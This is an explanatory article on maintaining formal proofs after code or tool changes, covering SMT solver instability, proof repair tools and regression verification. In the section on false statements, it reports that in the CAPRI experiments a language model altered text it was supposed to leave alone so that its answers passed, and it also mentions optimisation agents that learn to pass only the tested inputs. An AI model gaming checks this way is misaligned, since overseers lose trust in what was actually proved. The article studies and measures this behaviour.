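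RefactorProof measures whether a proof still works without edits after the code changes, and the repair test covers only one kind of failure, so neither measures the general effort of maintaining proofs. In the direct comparison between models and reference proofs, the typical program was one line long and no program was recursive (defined in terms of itself). The models had at most 32 billion parameters and solved no more than 17% of the original tasks, far less than current systems would. Proofs about larger programs have more details to depend on, so they may break more easily, but stronger models may also write better proofs.

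### Why renaming a variable can defeat a solver

An SMT-based verifier often has no proof script to break, because the solver searches for a new proof every time. The solver receives a list of known facts and the negation of the goal, and looks for a contradiction. For `approve`, the list would include `spent + a` ≤ `limit`, `new_spent` = `spent + a` and `new_spent` > `limit`, which cannot all be true.

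Real queries are much longer. *Sundance* (Shah, Jones and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a short function that finds an upper bound for a list of numbers. The query for one of its obligations has about 6,000 lines, because the verifier adds general facts about lists and other standard structures. Many of these facts begin with "for all *x*", and the solver has to choose which values of *x* to try. It misses the proof if it tries too few and runs out of time if it tries too many.

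Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues (2026), in *A Deeper Look at Depth*, show how the order of the search can decide the result. Take three facts:

1. For all *x*, *f*(*x* + 1) > *f*(*x*).
2. *f*(0) > 0.
3. *f*(3) < 0.

Substituting 0, 1 and 2 into the general fact gives *f*(3) > *f*(2) > *f*(1) > *f*(0) > 0, which contradicts *f*(3) < 0. But a solver could keep substituting 3, 4, 5 and so on forever, so it counts how many steps separate each new term from the original facts and stops at a limit, here three.

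Suppose the query contains another general fact that leads straight from *f*(0) to *f*(2). The solver counts this fact as three steps because it also produces many other terms. With the same facts, the result can then depend on which route the solver takes first. If it reaches *f*(2) by two ordinary steps, it has one step left and completes the proof. If it uses the direct route first, it may record *f*(2) as three steps away, stop there and return "unknown".

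The order of the solver's search can depend on the order of the facts it receives and on the names in them, so moving a function within a file or renaming a variable can change the search. This sensitivity is called *instability*. When it makes a proof fail, the solver returns "unknown" or runs out of time, and neither result means that the property is false.

### How common instability is

In *Mariposa*, Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues (2023) made the first large measurement of solver instability. For each of 17,043 queries from six verification projects, they made 60 variants by reordering the facts, 60 by renaming symbols and 60 by changing the solver's random seed. They gave the solver, Z3, a minute for each variant. Broadly, they called a query unstable if Z3 solved between 5% and 95% of its variants.

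With the newest version of Z3 at the time, 2.6% of the queries were unstable. The worst project was a Dafny version of Komodo, a small security monitor, with 103 unstable queries out of 2,054. Even a few unstable queries can be a nuisance, because verification succeeds only if every query does. If an edit disturbed ten queries that each independently had a 90% chance of passing, at least one would fail 65% of the time. The failure may be in code the programmer did not write. When several people or agents work in parallel, it may appear only after someone combines their changes.

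Giving the solver more time helped little, since many queries were still unstable with limits of up to two and a half minutes. Careful engineering helped more. In a verified compiler for WebAssembly, a code format for web browsers, only 4 of 1,755 queries were unstable. Its developers had worked hard to prevent instability, for example by turning off the solver's methods for multiplying variables and by limiting the general facts in each query. Zhou and colleagues think their figures understate instability during development, because they studied finished projects whose developers had already fixed the most troublesome proofs.

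Some newer projects are more stable. *Tunable Automation in Automated Program Verification* applied Mariposa to projects in Verus, a verifier for Rust. It found no unstable queries among 363 in one project and five among 1,472 in another, although the unstable share was four times as high in a minimised version of the second project. Difficult queries remain a problem. In *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026) reordered the facts in queries from several other kinds of tool. One was a type of model checker, a tool that searches a program's possible states for errors. With Z3, 8% of its randomly chosen queries were unstable, compared with 29% of its hard ones. In a few cases the solver took nearly 16 minutes with the facts in their original order and almost no time with them in the best order.

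Researchers have also found causes that can be fixed. Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues, in *Context Pruning for More Robust SMT-based Program Verification*, attribute 78% of the instability in existing sets of queries to irrelevant facts. Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues, in *A Conjecture Regarding SMT Instability*, traced six of 11 unstable queries to bugs in Z3, two to unsuitable settings and three to wrong expectations about how the solver uses general facts. They did not choose the queries systematically, so the proportions may not be typical, but the results support their view that much instability is an engineering problem rather than an unavoidable consequence of automation.

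Their later work on counting steps supports it too. Z3 5.0 includes a correction that makes the solver always use the shortest route it has found to a term. On 55 queries, most of them known to be unstable, with 100 versions of each, the number of "unknown" results fell from 489 to 29. Timeouts fell only from 1,813 to 1,779, so about a third of the runs still failed. Shah and colleagues still describe instability as a major challenge for solvers.

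### When the tools change and the code does not

A proof can also fail when nobody has edited the program. Zhou and colleagues found 285 queries that were stable in one version of Z3 but unstable in a version released less than a year later. They traced two thirds of these to two changes in Z3's code, which together added 26 lines and removed five. Both changed how Z3 ordered the parts of "or" statements. Z3's developers had independently identified the same two changes and corrected the problem.

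In *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, Ochem (2026) describes memory operations that he had proved correct seven years earlier in SPARK, a language for high-integrity software. The code had not changed and was still correct, but the latest prover could no longer prove it. He expected to spend several days repairing the proof, but a coding agent did it in about an hour. This is a single example from an executive at AdaCore, which develops SPARK.

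Changing to a different solver can be harder still. Shah and colleagues ran 11,674 queries from verified Dafny projects on several solvers, with a one-minute limit per query. Z3 solved 98.0%, and no other solver solved more than 74%. This gap may overstate Z3's general advantage, because the projects' developers had used Z3 throughout and would have rewritten any proof it could not complete, so their code gradually came to suit it.

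Projects can avoid these failures by staying with one version of their tools. In 2023, the verification language F* still used a Z3 release about four years old. But a project that delays upgrading misses improvements such as the correction in Z3 5.0, and the longer it waits, the more proofs may fail at once when it does upgrade.

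## Repairing an old proof after the code changes

*Proof repair* means adapting an existing proof to changed code or a changed specification. Ordinary proof automation instead searches for a proof from scratch every time, even if the previous version of the program had a valid one. Ringer (2021), in *Proof Repair*, describes repair as automation that also examines how the program has changed and uses this information to fix the proof.

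Repairing an old proof can be easier than writing a new one because most of the old argument usually still holds. Galois, a software verification company, points out in *Proofs Should Repair Themselves* that constructing a complete proof from nothing is immensely difficult, but after a moderate edit, a tool can search for a new proof close to the correct proof of the earlier software. In 1977, by contrast, the computer scientists Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis saw no reason why a modified program should be easier to verify than the original.

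Gopinathan, Keoliya and Sergey (2023), in *Mostly Automated Proof Repair for Verified Libraries*, distinguish three kinds of change that can break a proof:

- changes to data types, as when the spending guard stores the amount remaining instead of the amount spent
- changes to specifications and invariants, as when the owner wants the limit to cover reservations too
- changes to the program's logic, as when a programmer reorganises the test inside `approve`

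Three tools for the proof assistant Rocq show how much a program can learn from such differences.

### Learning a patch from one repaired proof

People write Rocq proofs as scripts, but Rocq turns each script into a *proof term*, a complete derivation that its kernel can check. Scripts omit many details, because commands such as `auto` make Rocq search for the missing steps. Repair tools therefore often compare proof terms instead of scripts.

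PUMPKIN PATCH, which Ringer, Yazdani and colleagues (2018), in *Adapting Proof Automation to Adapt Proofs*, introduced, learns from an example. A person repairs one broken proof, and the tool extracts a small lemma, or *patch*, that may repair others. Suppose a library contains this theorem about whole numbers: if *n* ≤ *m* and *m* ≤ *p*, then *n* ≤ *p* + 1. Someone replaces it with a stronger one, which concludes that *n* ≤ *p*. Later proofs that applied the old theorem now fail, because the new conclusion has a different form. PUMPKIN PATCH compares the two versions as follows:

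1. It compares the statements. To use the new theorem in place of the old one, a proof needs a step from *n* ≤ *p* to *n* ≤ *p* + 1.
2. It compares the proof terms. Both are proofs by induction that start with the case *p* = *m*. The new proof uses *n* ≤ *m* directly, while the old one goes on to derive *n* ≤ *m* + 1. This extra step is a candidate for the patch.
3. The candidate is only about *m*, so the tool generalises it to any number and then applies it to *p*.

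A later proof can now apply the patch with the new theorem to reach its old conclusion. In this example, the scripts for the two theorems are identical, so comparing them would have found nothing.

Ringer and colleagues tried PUMPKIN PATCH on a change from the history of CompCert, a verified C compiler. The developers had altered the definition of a machine integer from 0 ≤ *z* < *modulus* to −1 < *z* < *modulus*. The two conditions are equivalent for whole numbers, but proofs written for the first form broke. The team repaired one of them with a command for arithmetic, and the tool extracted a lemma that derives the old condition from the new one. The same command did not fix a second proof, which passed once the team added the lemma to the facts that Rocq's search could use.

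Patches like this could save the most work when a widely used library changes. In one case, a new definition in Rocq's standard library broke 18 proofs there. The developer repaired them and then made 12 more commits to update other projects, but outside users had to work out the same repair themselves. The team hoped a tool could learn the patch from the developer's repairs and apply it to users' proofs. The prototype found patches but did not apply them, and it could not handle changes such as an extra parameter. The team also chose changes it could isolate, and made minor edits to some proofs so that the tool could process them.

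### Carrying proofs from one data type to another

PUMPKIN Pi, an extension of PUMPKIN PATCH, repairs proofs after a change to a data type. Ringer, Porter and colleagues (2020), in *Proof Repair across Type Equivalences*, explain it with lists. In Rocq a list is either empty (`nil`) or consists of an element in front of another list (`cons`). `nil` and `cons` are the type's *constructors*. Suppose a programmer swaps their order in the definition:

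```
Old.list = nil | cons element list
New.list = cons element list | nil
```

Both types describe the same lists. But a proof by induction has one case for each constructor, in the order the definition gives them, so a script that handles the empty list first may now apply its commands to the wrong case.

PUMPKIN Pi needs an *equivalence* between the two types, which is a pair of functions that convert in opposite directions and undo each other:

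```
swap(Old.nil)      = New.nil
swap(Old.cons t l) = New.cons t (swap(l))

back(New.nil)      = Old.nil
back(New.cons t l) = Old.cons t (back(l))
```

`swap` converts the old list [1, 2] to the new list [1, 2], and `back` converts it back to the original. For this kind of change, PUMPKIN Pi finds both functions automatically and proves that `back(swap(l)) = l` and `swap(back(l)) = l` for every list.

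A project could now convert each new list into an old one, apply the old theorem and convert the result back, but it would have to keep the old type forever. PUMPKIN Pi instead rewrites the functions and proofs so that they no longer mention the old type. For example, the function `++`, which joins two lists, is defined by two cases. Joining `nil` to *m* gives *m*, and joining `cons t l` to *m* gives `cons t (l ++ m)`. The tool first replaces the old constructors and the division into cases with general descriptions, such as "the constructor for the empty list". It then replaces each description with the new type's version and simplifies the result. The new `++` has the same two cases in the opposite order.

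The same procedure works for proofs. One standard theorem is that `rev(x ++ y) = rev(y) ++ rev(x)`, where `rev` reverses a list. With *x* = [1, 2] and *y* = [3], both sides are [3, 2, 1]. PUMPKIN Pi converts the proof term along with `rev`, `++` and the two lemmas the proof uses. It then translates the new term into a suggested script that people can maintain. One command can repair the standard library's whole list module. Rocq checks the new terms, so a bug in PUMPKIN Pi cannot make a false theorem pass.

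An equivalence can also cover larger changes if someone proves additional facts. For example, if a programmer replaces ordinary lists with lists that record their own length, PUMPKIN Pi can convert the proofs, but a person has to prove that the lengths are right. The spending guard would need a similar additional proof if it stored `remaining` (`limit - spent`) instead of `spent`. With non-negative numbers, the conversion works in both directions only when `spent` ≤ `limit`, so the equivalence would depend on the guard's own invariant.

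The tool's benefits varied across eight case studies. Ringer and colleagues had struggled for days to write proofs about fixed-length lists by hand, but finished them in hours using the tool's suggested scripts, which still needed some editing. An engineer at Galois used PUMPKIN Pi to help verify part of TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, and reported that it was worth the time it took to learn. But repairing proofs after a switch from unary to binary numbers took about as long with the tool as by hand. The tool also saved no time when the team added a constructor to a small programming language, and the functions it repaired were inefficient. When the team only swapped the language's constructors, the tool repaired everything, but the old scripts would have worked anyway.

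Later work extends the method to more types. *Proof Repair across Quotient Type Equivalences* (2023) covers types in which several representations count as the same value, as 1/2 and 2/4 do for fractions. *Proof Repair and (Co)algebra Equivalences* (2026) describes mathematically which changes such tools can handle. This could help developers build them for Lean.

### Repairing proofs by running the old and new code

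Programmers often change how a function works without changing its data types or specification. A proof repair then can't rely on converting between old and new types, but the two versions of the function should still produce the same results. Gopinathan and colleagues built Sisyphus, a tool that repairs proofs about OCaml functions by comparing what the old and new versions do when they run.

Their main example comes from a widely used OCaml library. The function `to_array` copies a sequence into an array. The old version calculated the length of the sequence, created an array filled with copies of the first element, and then wrote each element into its place from left to right. It had to go through the sequence twice, which is slow if each element takes long to compute. The new version goes through it once, building a reversed list and counting as it goes. It then creates an array filled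 with the last element and writes the others from right to left. For the sequence [1, 2, 3], the array changes like this:

| Stage | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| New array | [1, 1, 1] | [3, 3, 3] |
| After one write | [1, 1, 1] | [3, 2, 3] |
| After two writes | [1, 2, 1] | [1, 2, 3] |
| After three writes | [1, 2, 3] | (already finished) |

The hard part of either proof is to find an invariant for the loop that fills the array. In the old version, the array always starts with the elements already visited, followed by copies of the first element. This is false in the new version, where the finished part grows from the other end. Sisyphus finds the new invariant and completes the proof in five steps:

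1. It builds an outline of the new proof from the structure of the new code and leaves a gap where the invariant should go.
2. It runs both versions on the same random inputs and records the values of their variables. From this it works out which parts of the code correspond. The two loops match because both end with the array [1, 2, 3], although they fill it in different directions.
3. It takes the old invariant for the matching loop and removes some of the details. What remains is a template of the form "one list, followed by another list with some elements removed". The tool fills the template with functions, constants and variables from the old proof and the specification to produce candidates.
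4. It tests the candidates on actual runs. One candidate for `to_array` requires all elements of the array to be equal. That fits [3, 3, 3] but fails after the first write, which gives [3, 2, 3], so Sisyphus rejects it without attempting a proof. The correct candidate describes the array as copies of the last element followed by the finished part of the sequence.
5. It puts a surviving candidate into the outline and tries to prove the remaining obligations. Any that it cannot prove go to a person.

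Sisyphus uses the existing correctness proof of the loop function to determine when to test an invariant. That proof already identifies the points where the invariant must hold, so Sisyphus evaluates the proof on a particular input and turns those points into tests. Testing is important because there can be so many candidate invariants. The `to_array` search covered about 620 billion combinations, yet the whole repair took 58 seconds, partly because Sisyphus separately tests the part of a candidate that describes memory.

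The team tested Sisyphus on 14 changed functions. Ten came from real libraries, although the team wrote the new versions of two of these. The tool found valid invariants for all 14 and needed less than two minutes for most. It automatically proved 23 of the 46 remaining obligations. People proved the rest, which took at most 18 minutes per function. Specifying and proving each original function had taken between 10 minutes and 5 hours. This comparison probably overstates the time saved, because a person proving the new version by hand could also have reused the specification and ideas from the original.

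Before Sisyphus could start, people had to specify and prove the old versions, rewrite loops as calls to standard loop functions, and write about 700 lines of proof-search commands for this kind of program. The method also assumes that the old proof contains the concepts the new one needs. For one function, the new proof required the fact that filtering a list twice has the same effect as filtering it once. Nobody had proved this before, so a person had to add it. Sisyphus could not repair the proof for a version of `to_array` that copies elements in batches, because the new invariant has to join a list of lists and nothing in the old proof does that.

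### Repair with language models

A language model can introduce concepts that the old proof lacks, and it doesn't need a separate program for each kind of change. *Baldur* (First and Ringer, 2023) demonstrated an early version of the loop that coding agents now use routinely. One model wrote a complete Isabelle proof from the theorem's statement. If Isabelle rejected it, a second model received the statement, the failed proof and the error message, and wrote another.

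One theorem, for example, concerned sums over a set that could be finite or infinite. Baldur attempted an induction without separating these two cases, and Isabelle returned an error on line 1 because it could not determine which induction rule to use. The message showed where the proof failed but not how to fix it. To collect training data for the repair model, the team had the first model generate one proof of each training theorem and kept the failures. They then trained the repair model to produce the original human proof when given the failed proof and its error message.

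The smaller of two models proved 34.8% of 6,336 test theorems when it had 16 attempts to write each proof from scratch, and 36.3% when half of the attempts were repairs. A repair model that saw the failed proof but not the error message did no better than fresh attempts, so the message seems to have been crucial. These models would be very weak by current standards, but the comparison still shows what information helped.

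Later systems have gained more from repair. In *Fix, Not Just Resample* (2026), allowing two repairs raised a Lean prover's success rate from 19.1% to 31.5% on a set of competition problems. The prover kept every proof it had found without repair, though repairing was slower than making fresh attempts. *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback* (2026) introduces APRIL, a training set that pairs faulty Lean proofs and their error messages with corrected proofs. A four-billion-parameter model trained on APRIL repaired proofs better than larger open models built for proving theorems.

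Some repair steps don't need a model. The prover in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) salvages parts of proof steps that the proof assistant has rejected. If the model chose a relevant fact but combined it with an unsuitable command, the prover tries the fact with other common commands. If the model named a fact that doesn't exist, the prover looks for similar ones that do.

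*CAPRI* (Woodcock, Leite and colleagues, 2026) tested five ways of using language models to repair twelve failed proofs from four Isabelle projects. Each method had three attempts at each proof, and 138 of the 180 attempts produced valid repairs. Asking the model for a single answer succeeded in 22 of 36 attempts, while the best method, which let the model try repeatedly within each attempt, succeeded in 32. The methods differed in several ways at once, so repetition may not explain the whole difference.

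### Failed attempts and real changes

Many of these results concern proofs that never worked. Baldur, for instance, repairs its own failed proofs. A proof broken by a real software change was correct for the previous version, which should often make repair easier, since only part of it may need changing. But the change may also have made the theorem false, whereas Baldur's test theorems all had known proofs. A high success rate at repairing failed attempts therefore does not show that a system would recognise a harmful code change.

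Failed attempts are common in datasets because they are easy to produce. A model can generate thousands, and a program can damage correct proofs to create more. *Building A Proof-Oriented Programmer That Is 64% Better Than GPT-4o* (2025) used both methods for the verification language F\*. *ProofPatch* (2026) includes 72 Lean repair tasks in which the old proof is missing, so they test how well an agent can rewrite a proof from scratch rather than how well it uses the old one. *VerusWeave* (2026) tests repairs to proofs about concurrent Rust programs, in which several activities run at once. Agents must complete the proof without changing the code or the specification, so the benchmark does not test whether they can tell when the code is wrong.

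Data on changed software is rarer. *Automated Reasoning Repair* (2023) describes the problem of repairing correctness proofs after code changes and offers a public dataset. Mandiga and Li's RefactorProof also starts with valid proofs, but its edits are mechanical and never change what a program does. Some of the best recent evidence on real updates comes from mathematics. *Lean Pool* (2026) describes an archive of formal mathematics that agents update when Lean or its main mathematical library, Mathlib, changes. The projects' proofs were valid before each upgrade, so the failures resemble those in software whose tools or libraries have changed.

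| Lean upgrade | Projects tested | Projects that failed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.30.0-rc2 to 4.31.0-rc1 | 59 | 44 | 75% |
| 4.31.0-rc1 to 4.32.0-rc1 | 91 | 58 | 64% |
| 4.32.0-rc1 to 4.33.0-rc1 | 143 | 100 | 70% |
| 4.33.0-rc1 to 4.33.0-rc2 | 145 | 19 | 13% |

The archive's workflow tests the unchanged projects in the new environment, assigns the failures to agents and then checks all the repaired projects together. After some further work on shared code, the archive passed the combined check on the stable release. Agents can therefore help keep a large collection of proofs working through real changes. But a mathematical theorem rarely becomes false because someone updates a library, so these repairs probably seldom involved deciding whether the statement still held.

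Library developers can prevent some of this work. According to *Growing Mathlib* (2025), Lean lets them mark an old name as outdated and direct users to its replacement, so renaming a theorem need not immediately break other projects. In principle, they could also write programs that automatically update users' code after almost any change. *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (2026) reports that an agent under human supervision helped complete the Rocq proofs of a memory manager that people had begun to extend.

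### Telling a hard proof from a false statement

No method can repair the proof of a theorem that has become false. Change B, which adds a fee to each purchase but leaves it out of the test, makes the theorem false because the guard can now exceed its limit. The right response is to find a case where this happens, called a *counterexample*, and correct the code. Galois suggested that repair tools might eventually show that a proof cannot be repaired and propose a change to the program.

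Repeated failure to find a proof is only weak evidence that the statement is false. In *Proof-Carrying Evolution* (2026), a language model failed in all four attempts at a proof obligation about a system with thrusters. Once given a particular algebraic identity, it proved the obligation on the first attempt, in about a minute and a half. Two of the failed attempts had also contained the identity, so it is unclear why they failed.

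It therefore makes sense for an agent to look for counterexamples while it looks for a proof. After change B, the proof needs this statement: if `spent` ≤ `limit` and `spent + a` ≤ `limit`, then `spent + a + fee` ≤ `limit`. A program could try all 16 cases in which each of the four numbers is 0 or 1. Three are counterexamples. In the simplest, the fee is 1 and the other numbers are 0. An SMT solver can do a similar search without listing the cases. If it returns specific values, the agent can check them by calculation, but if it returns "unknown" or runs out of time, the agent still doesn't know whether the statement is true.

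A counterexample to one proof obligation doesn't always mean that the safety property is false. With the counter that goes up in twos, the step from 5 to 7 showed only that "the counter is not 7" was too weak an invariant, because the counter never reaches 5. To show that the property is false, the agent has to find a run from the initial state that violates it. For change B, a run with one purchase is enough. If the limit is 100 and nothing has been spent, a purchase of 100 passes the test, and the fee brings the total to 101.

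| What the agent finds | What it means | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A run from the start that violates the property | The property is false | Correct the code |
| A failing step from a state that the program cannot reach | The invariant is too weak | Strengthen the invariant |
| Neither a proof nor a counterexample | The question is open | Keep searching or ask a person |

In a proof assistant, an agent can also try to prove that the statement is false. If it succeeds, the checker confirms the proof, so nobody has to rely on the agent's judgement. But no procedure can decide for every program whether such a statement is true, and tests can miss rare failures. For example, if the fee applied only to purchases above 10,000, a search through small numbers would miss the failure.

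An agent that cannot prove a false statement may change the statement instead. In the CAPRI experiments, Isabelle accepted 144 of the final answers, but in six of them the model had altered text it was supposed to leave alone. A separate program that compared each answer with the permitted edits caught all six. These answers all came from methods that let the model edit the whole file and try repeatedly. When the model could edit only the proof, it made no forbidden changes and produced almost as many valid repairs (29 of 36, compared with 31 for the corresponding whole-file method). *ProofPatch* tests for this behavior directly with 50 tasks in which a program first changes a theorem, usually into a false one, and then locks it. When the theorem is false, an agent that follows the rules has to report failure.

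With change B, correcting the code also makes the proof easy to repair. If the programmer changes the test to `spent + a + fee <= limit`, the test compares the limit with the same value that the next line stores in `spent`. The second line of the old proof works again once it includes the fee, and the other two lines stay the same.

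## Proving that the new version behaves like the old one

Proof repair adapts the old proof to the new code. *Regression verification* instead keeps the old proof unchanged and adds a second proof that the new version behaves like the old one, so the old version serves as the specification. The name comes from regression testing, in which programmers run both versions on the same inputs and look for differences. In *Regression Verification*, Strichman and Godlin proposed proving that the versions agree on all inputs instead of testing some of them.

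Checking the new version against the old one means nobody has to describe in a formal language what the program should do. It can also be easier than verifying the new version from scratch, although no procedure can solve every case of either problem. Godlin and Strichman point out in *Regression verification* that the work divides naturally into pairs of matching functions. Felsing, Grebing and colleagues (2014) write in *Automating Regression Verification* that the effort depends mainly on how much the two versions differ, not on their size. If so, an agent that changes three lines of a large verified program may need only a short proof.

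### How the old guarantee carries over

Suppose an earlier proof shows that the old function's output, *f*(*x*), has some property for every input *x*, and a new proof shows that the new function's output, *f′*(*x*), equals *f*(*x*) for every *x*. Then *f′*(*x*) has the property too. This last step is equally short however long the old proof is.

In the spending guard, the input to `approve` is `spent`, `limit` and the amount `a`, and the result is the answer and the new value of `spent`. The old theorem is that if `spent` ≤ `limit` before a call, then `spent` ≤ `limit` after it. Any new version that gives the same result as the old one for every input also satisfies this theorem.

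In Mandiga and Li's refactoring experiment, the old proofs could not use the equivalence proofs. If they had been able to, each old theorem would have carried over to each edited program, preventing every failure. The drawback of using equivalence proofs is that a project has to keep the old function and its proof as a reference, even if the old function never runs again.

Two versions of a program can return the same results but differ in running time or memory use. Suppose a function compares a guess with a secret password, and a programmer changes it to stop at the first wrong character. It accepts and rejects the same guesses as before, but an attacker who times it can now work out how many characters were right before the first wrong one.

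Equal results also don't guarantee that nothing bad happens during the call. A new `approve` could add the amount to `spent` first and subtract it if the total is too high. Its results would be the same, but `spent` would briefly exceed `limit`, and another part of the program could read the wrong value then. Programs whose parts run at the same time also need a different definition of equivalence. Chaki, Gurfinkel and Strichman (2012) note that under the usual definition, such a program is not equivalent to itself, since it can produce different outputs from the same input.

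Many programs also read files, send messages or run indefinitely. For such programs, *Inference rules for proving the equivalence of recursive procedures* (Godlin and Strichman, 2008) defines *reactive equivalence*, which requires both versions to emit the same sequence of outputs when given the same sequence of inputs. Felsing and colleagues recommend testing alongside regression verification, because tests can check performance and how a program interacts with the software and hardware beneath it.

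### Matching functions and hiding their calls

The obvious way to compare two functions is to write a small program that calls both with the same arbitrary input and to ask a verifier whether the results can differ. This makes no use of the similarity between them, and any loops or recursion can defeat the verifier. Godlin and Strichman's method avoids both problems. Sayedoff and Strichman (2022), in *Regression verification of unbalanced recursive functions with multiple calls (long version)*, describe how a tool named RVT applies it:

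1. Rewrite each loop as a function that calls itself, and treat global variables as extra inputs and outputs.
2. Match each function in the old version with one in the new version that takes and returns the same kinds of values. If a function has no partner, try copying its code into the functions that call it.
3. Start with functions that call no others and work upwards. After proving a pair equivalent, replace every call to either function with a call to the same *unknown function*. The prover knows only that this function returns equal results for equal inputs.
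4. If two matched functions call themselves, replace those calls with the same unknown function as well, even though the pair has not yet passed.
5. Check whether the two bodies, which now contain no loops or recursion, return the same result for every input. Automatic tools can usually do this.

Godlin and Strichman's example is the greatest common divisor of two numbers, which two programmers might write like this:

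```
gcd1(a, b):
    if b == 0:
        return a
    a = a mod b
    return gcd1(b, a)

gcd2(x, y):
    z = x
    if y > 0:
        z = gcd2(y, z mod y)
    return z
```

The proof replaces both recursive calls with an unknown function H. If the second number is 0, both bodies return the first number. Otherwise `gcd1` returns H(`b`, `a mod b`) and `gcd2` returns H(`y`, `x mod y`). When `a` = `x` and `b` = `y`, these are calls to the same function with the same inputs, so the results are equal. The proof does not depend on what H computes, or even on what a common divisor is.

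The proof rule behind step 4 has this form:

- **Assume** that the recursive calls in *f* and *f′* return equal results for equal inputs.
- **Prove** from this that the bodies of *f* and *f′* return equal results for equal inputs.
- **Conclude** that *f* and *f′* return equal results for equal inputs whenever both finish.

This reasoning is valid for any run that finishes, even though it assumes what it sets out to prove. The deepest call in such a run makes no further calls, so comparing the bodies is enough, without the assumption, to show that the two versions agree on that call. The proof for the call above it relies only on that result, the next relies on those two, and so on up to the original call.

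### Why termination needs its own proof

The argument fails for a run that never finishes, because it has no deepest call. The rule therefore proves only *partial equivalence*, meaning that if both versions finish, they return the same result. Suppose someone adds a line at the start of `gcd2` that calls `gcd2` with the same numbers and ignores the result. The new `gcd2` calls itself forever, but the rule still proves the two functions partially equivalent because the unknown function always returns something.

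Two versions of a function are partially equivalent if they return the same output on every input for which both finish, so a function that never finishes is partially equivalent to every other function. This means a series of edits can lose a safety property even if each version is partially equivalent to the one before it. Suppose version 1 of a spending guard enforces the limit, version 2 never answers and version 3 approves everything. Version 2 cannot overspend and is partially equivalent to both of the others, but version 3 is unsafe. A project that accepts a long series of edits should therefore also prove that termination is preserved, or compare each version directly with the one it originally verified.

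Godlin and Strichman give a separate rule for *mutual termination*, which means that one version finishes exactly when the other does. The rule applies if the functions are partially equivalent and make their matching calls under the same conditions and with the same inputs. Both original `gcd` functions call themselves exactly when the second number is not 0, and they pass on the same two numbers, so neither can keep calling itself after the other has stopped. The rule does not require a proof that either function finishes.

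The method often fails when the two versions call themselves with different arguments. Sayedoff and Strichman compare two ways of computing Fibonacci numbers. For *n* = 4, one version calls itself with 3 and 2, and the other with 2 and 1. The unknown function's value at 3 has no counterpart in the second version, so the proof fails. Replacing the first version's call for *n* − 1 with a copy of the function's body solves the problem, because both versions then call themselves only with *n* − 2 and *n* − 3. Sayedoff and Strichman extended RVT to find such expansions automatically. Some equivalent pairs have no such expansion, such as a function that adds up a list from the start and one that does so from the end.

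### The spending guard again

After change A, `approve` calls a new helper function, `fits`, which doesn't exist in the old version. Copying the code of `fits` back into `approve` makes the two versions identical, so the old theorem still holds, even though the old proof script fails on the new code.

Change B, which adds a fee without including it in the test, makes the two versions differ. With `spent` at 90, `limit` at 100, an amount of 10 and a fee of 1, both versions answer yes, but the old one leaves `spent` at 100 and the new one leaves it at 101. Because their tests are identical, the two versions give the same answer in every call that starts from the same values, so a comparison of answers alone would accept change B. The method detects the fault only because it also treats the global variable `spent` as an output.

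The corrected version of change B includes the fee in the test, but it still adds the fee to `spent`, so it also differs from the original. A counterexample to equivalence therefore shows that the behaviour changed, but not whether the change is harmful.

### Relating two loops or recursions

Godlin and Strichman's method always assumes that recursive calls with equal inputs give equal results. Felsing and colleagues built a tool, Rêve, that instead searches for an assumption suited to the two programs being compared. This assumption, which they call a *coupling predicate*, is an invariant that relates the two programs' states at matching points in their runs.

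One of their examples adds the whole numbers from 1 to *n*:

```
g1(n):
    if n <= 0:
        return 0
    return g1(n - 1) + n

g2(n, s):
    if n <= 0:
        return s
    return g2(n - 1, n + s)
```

The second version keeps a running total in `s`, which lets the computer run it with less memory. The goal is to show that `g1(n) = g2(n, 0)`. For *n* = 5, `g1` calls itself with 4 and then 3, while `g2` calls itself with (4, 5) and then (3, 9). The inputs no longer match, but at every step

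`g1(n) + s = g2(n, s)`.

At the third step, for example, `g1(3)` is 6 and `s` is 9, and `g2(3, 9)` is 15. If the relation holds for *n* − 1, it also holds for *n*:

`g2(n, s) = g2(n-1, n+s) = g1(n-1) + n + s = g1(n) + s`.

Setting `s` to 0 gives the goal. A solver found the relation in about three seconds. It did not need the formula for the sum, *n*(*n* + 1)/2, which a full specification of either function would have required.

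For two loops, the proof has to cover four cases: both loops continue, only the old one continues, only the new one continues, or both have finished. The relation between their states must still hold after each step and must imply equal results when both have finished.

With the better of two solvers, Rêve proved equivalence for 20 of 23 equivalent program pairs, compared with 8 for RVT. It also found counterexamples for all nine pairs that were not equivalent. The programs were tiny, with 16 to 53 lines for both versions together, and used only whole numbers, without lists or other data structures. One of the 20 proofs, for an optimised function that counts the digits of a number, worked only after someone expanded the loop by hand. Felsing and colleagues do not expect automatic proofs when a programmer replaces one algorithm with a completely different one.

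Language models can now propose these relations too. Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026), in *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, gave five models 200 pairs of equivalent programs in two small, unfamiliar languages. In one pair, both programs draw a row of pixels in a fractal image and have to set *x* and *y* to 0 before each new pixel. The old version sets them at the end of each pixel, while the new version sets them at the start of the next. Between pixels, (*x*, *y*) is therefore (0, 0) in the old version but can still be, for example, (5, 0) in the new one.

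In an informal explanation, Claude Opus 5.5 correctly concluded that the programs were equivalent, but falsely claimed that *x* and *y* always agree at the start of the loop. When it had to write a proof that a program could check, it eventually gave a correct relation with three cases. Before the first pixel, both versions have zeros. Between pixels, only the old version is certain to have them. After the last pixel, *x* and *y* agree.

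Across all models and pairs, the checker accepted 56.4% of the proofs at first and 80% after the models could revise them using its error messages. The two strongest models exceeded 97%. When models judged their own intermediate claims, they accepted 27 of 411 that a solver refuted, so an independent check is still necessary. Every pair was equivalent, so the results do not show how well the models would recognise a harmful change.

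### Faster code with a proof of equality

Optimisation suits regression verification because the new version is supposed to do exactly what the old one does. Tests are a poor safeguard for this task because an agent rewarded for passing them quickly may learn to handle only the tested inputs. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (Ye, Ghai and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit that found errors in 39.5% of the programs for graphics processors that one optimisation system had accepted.

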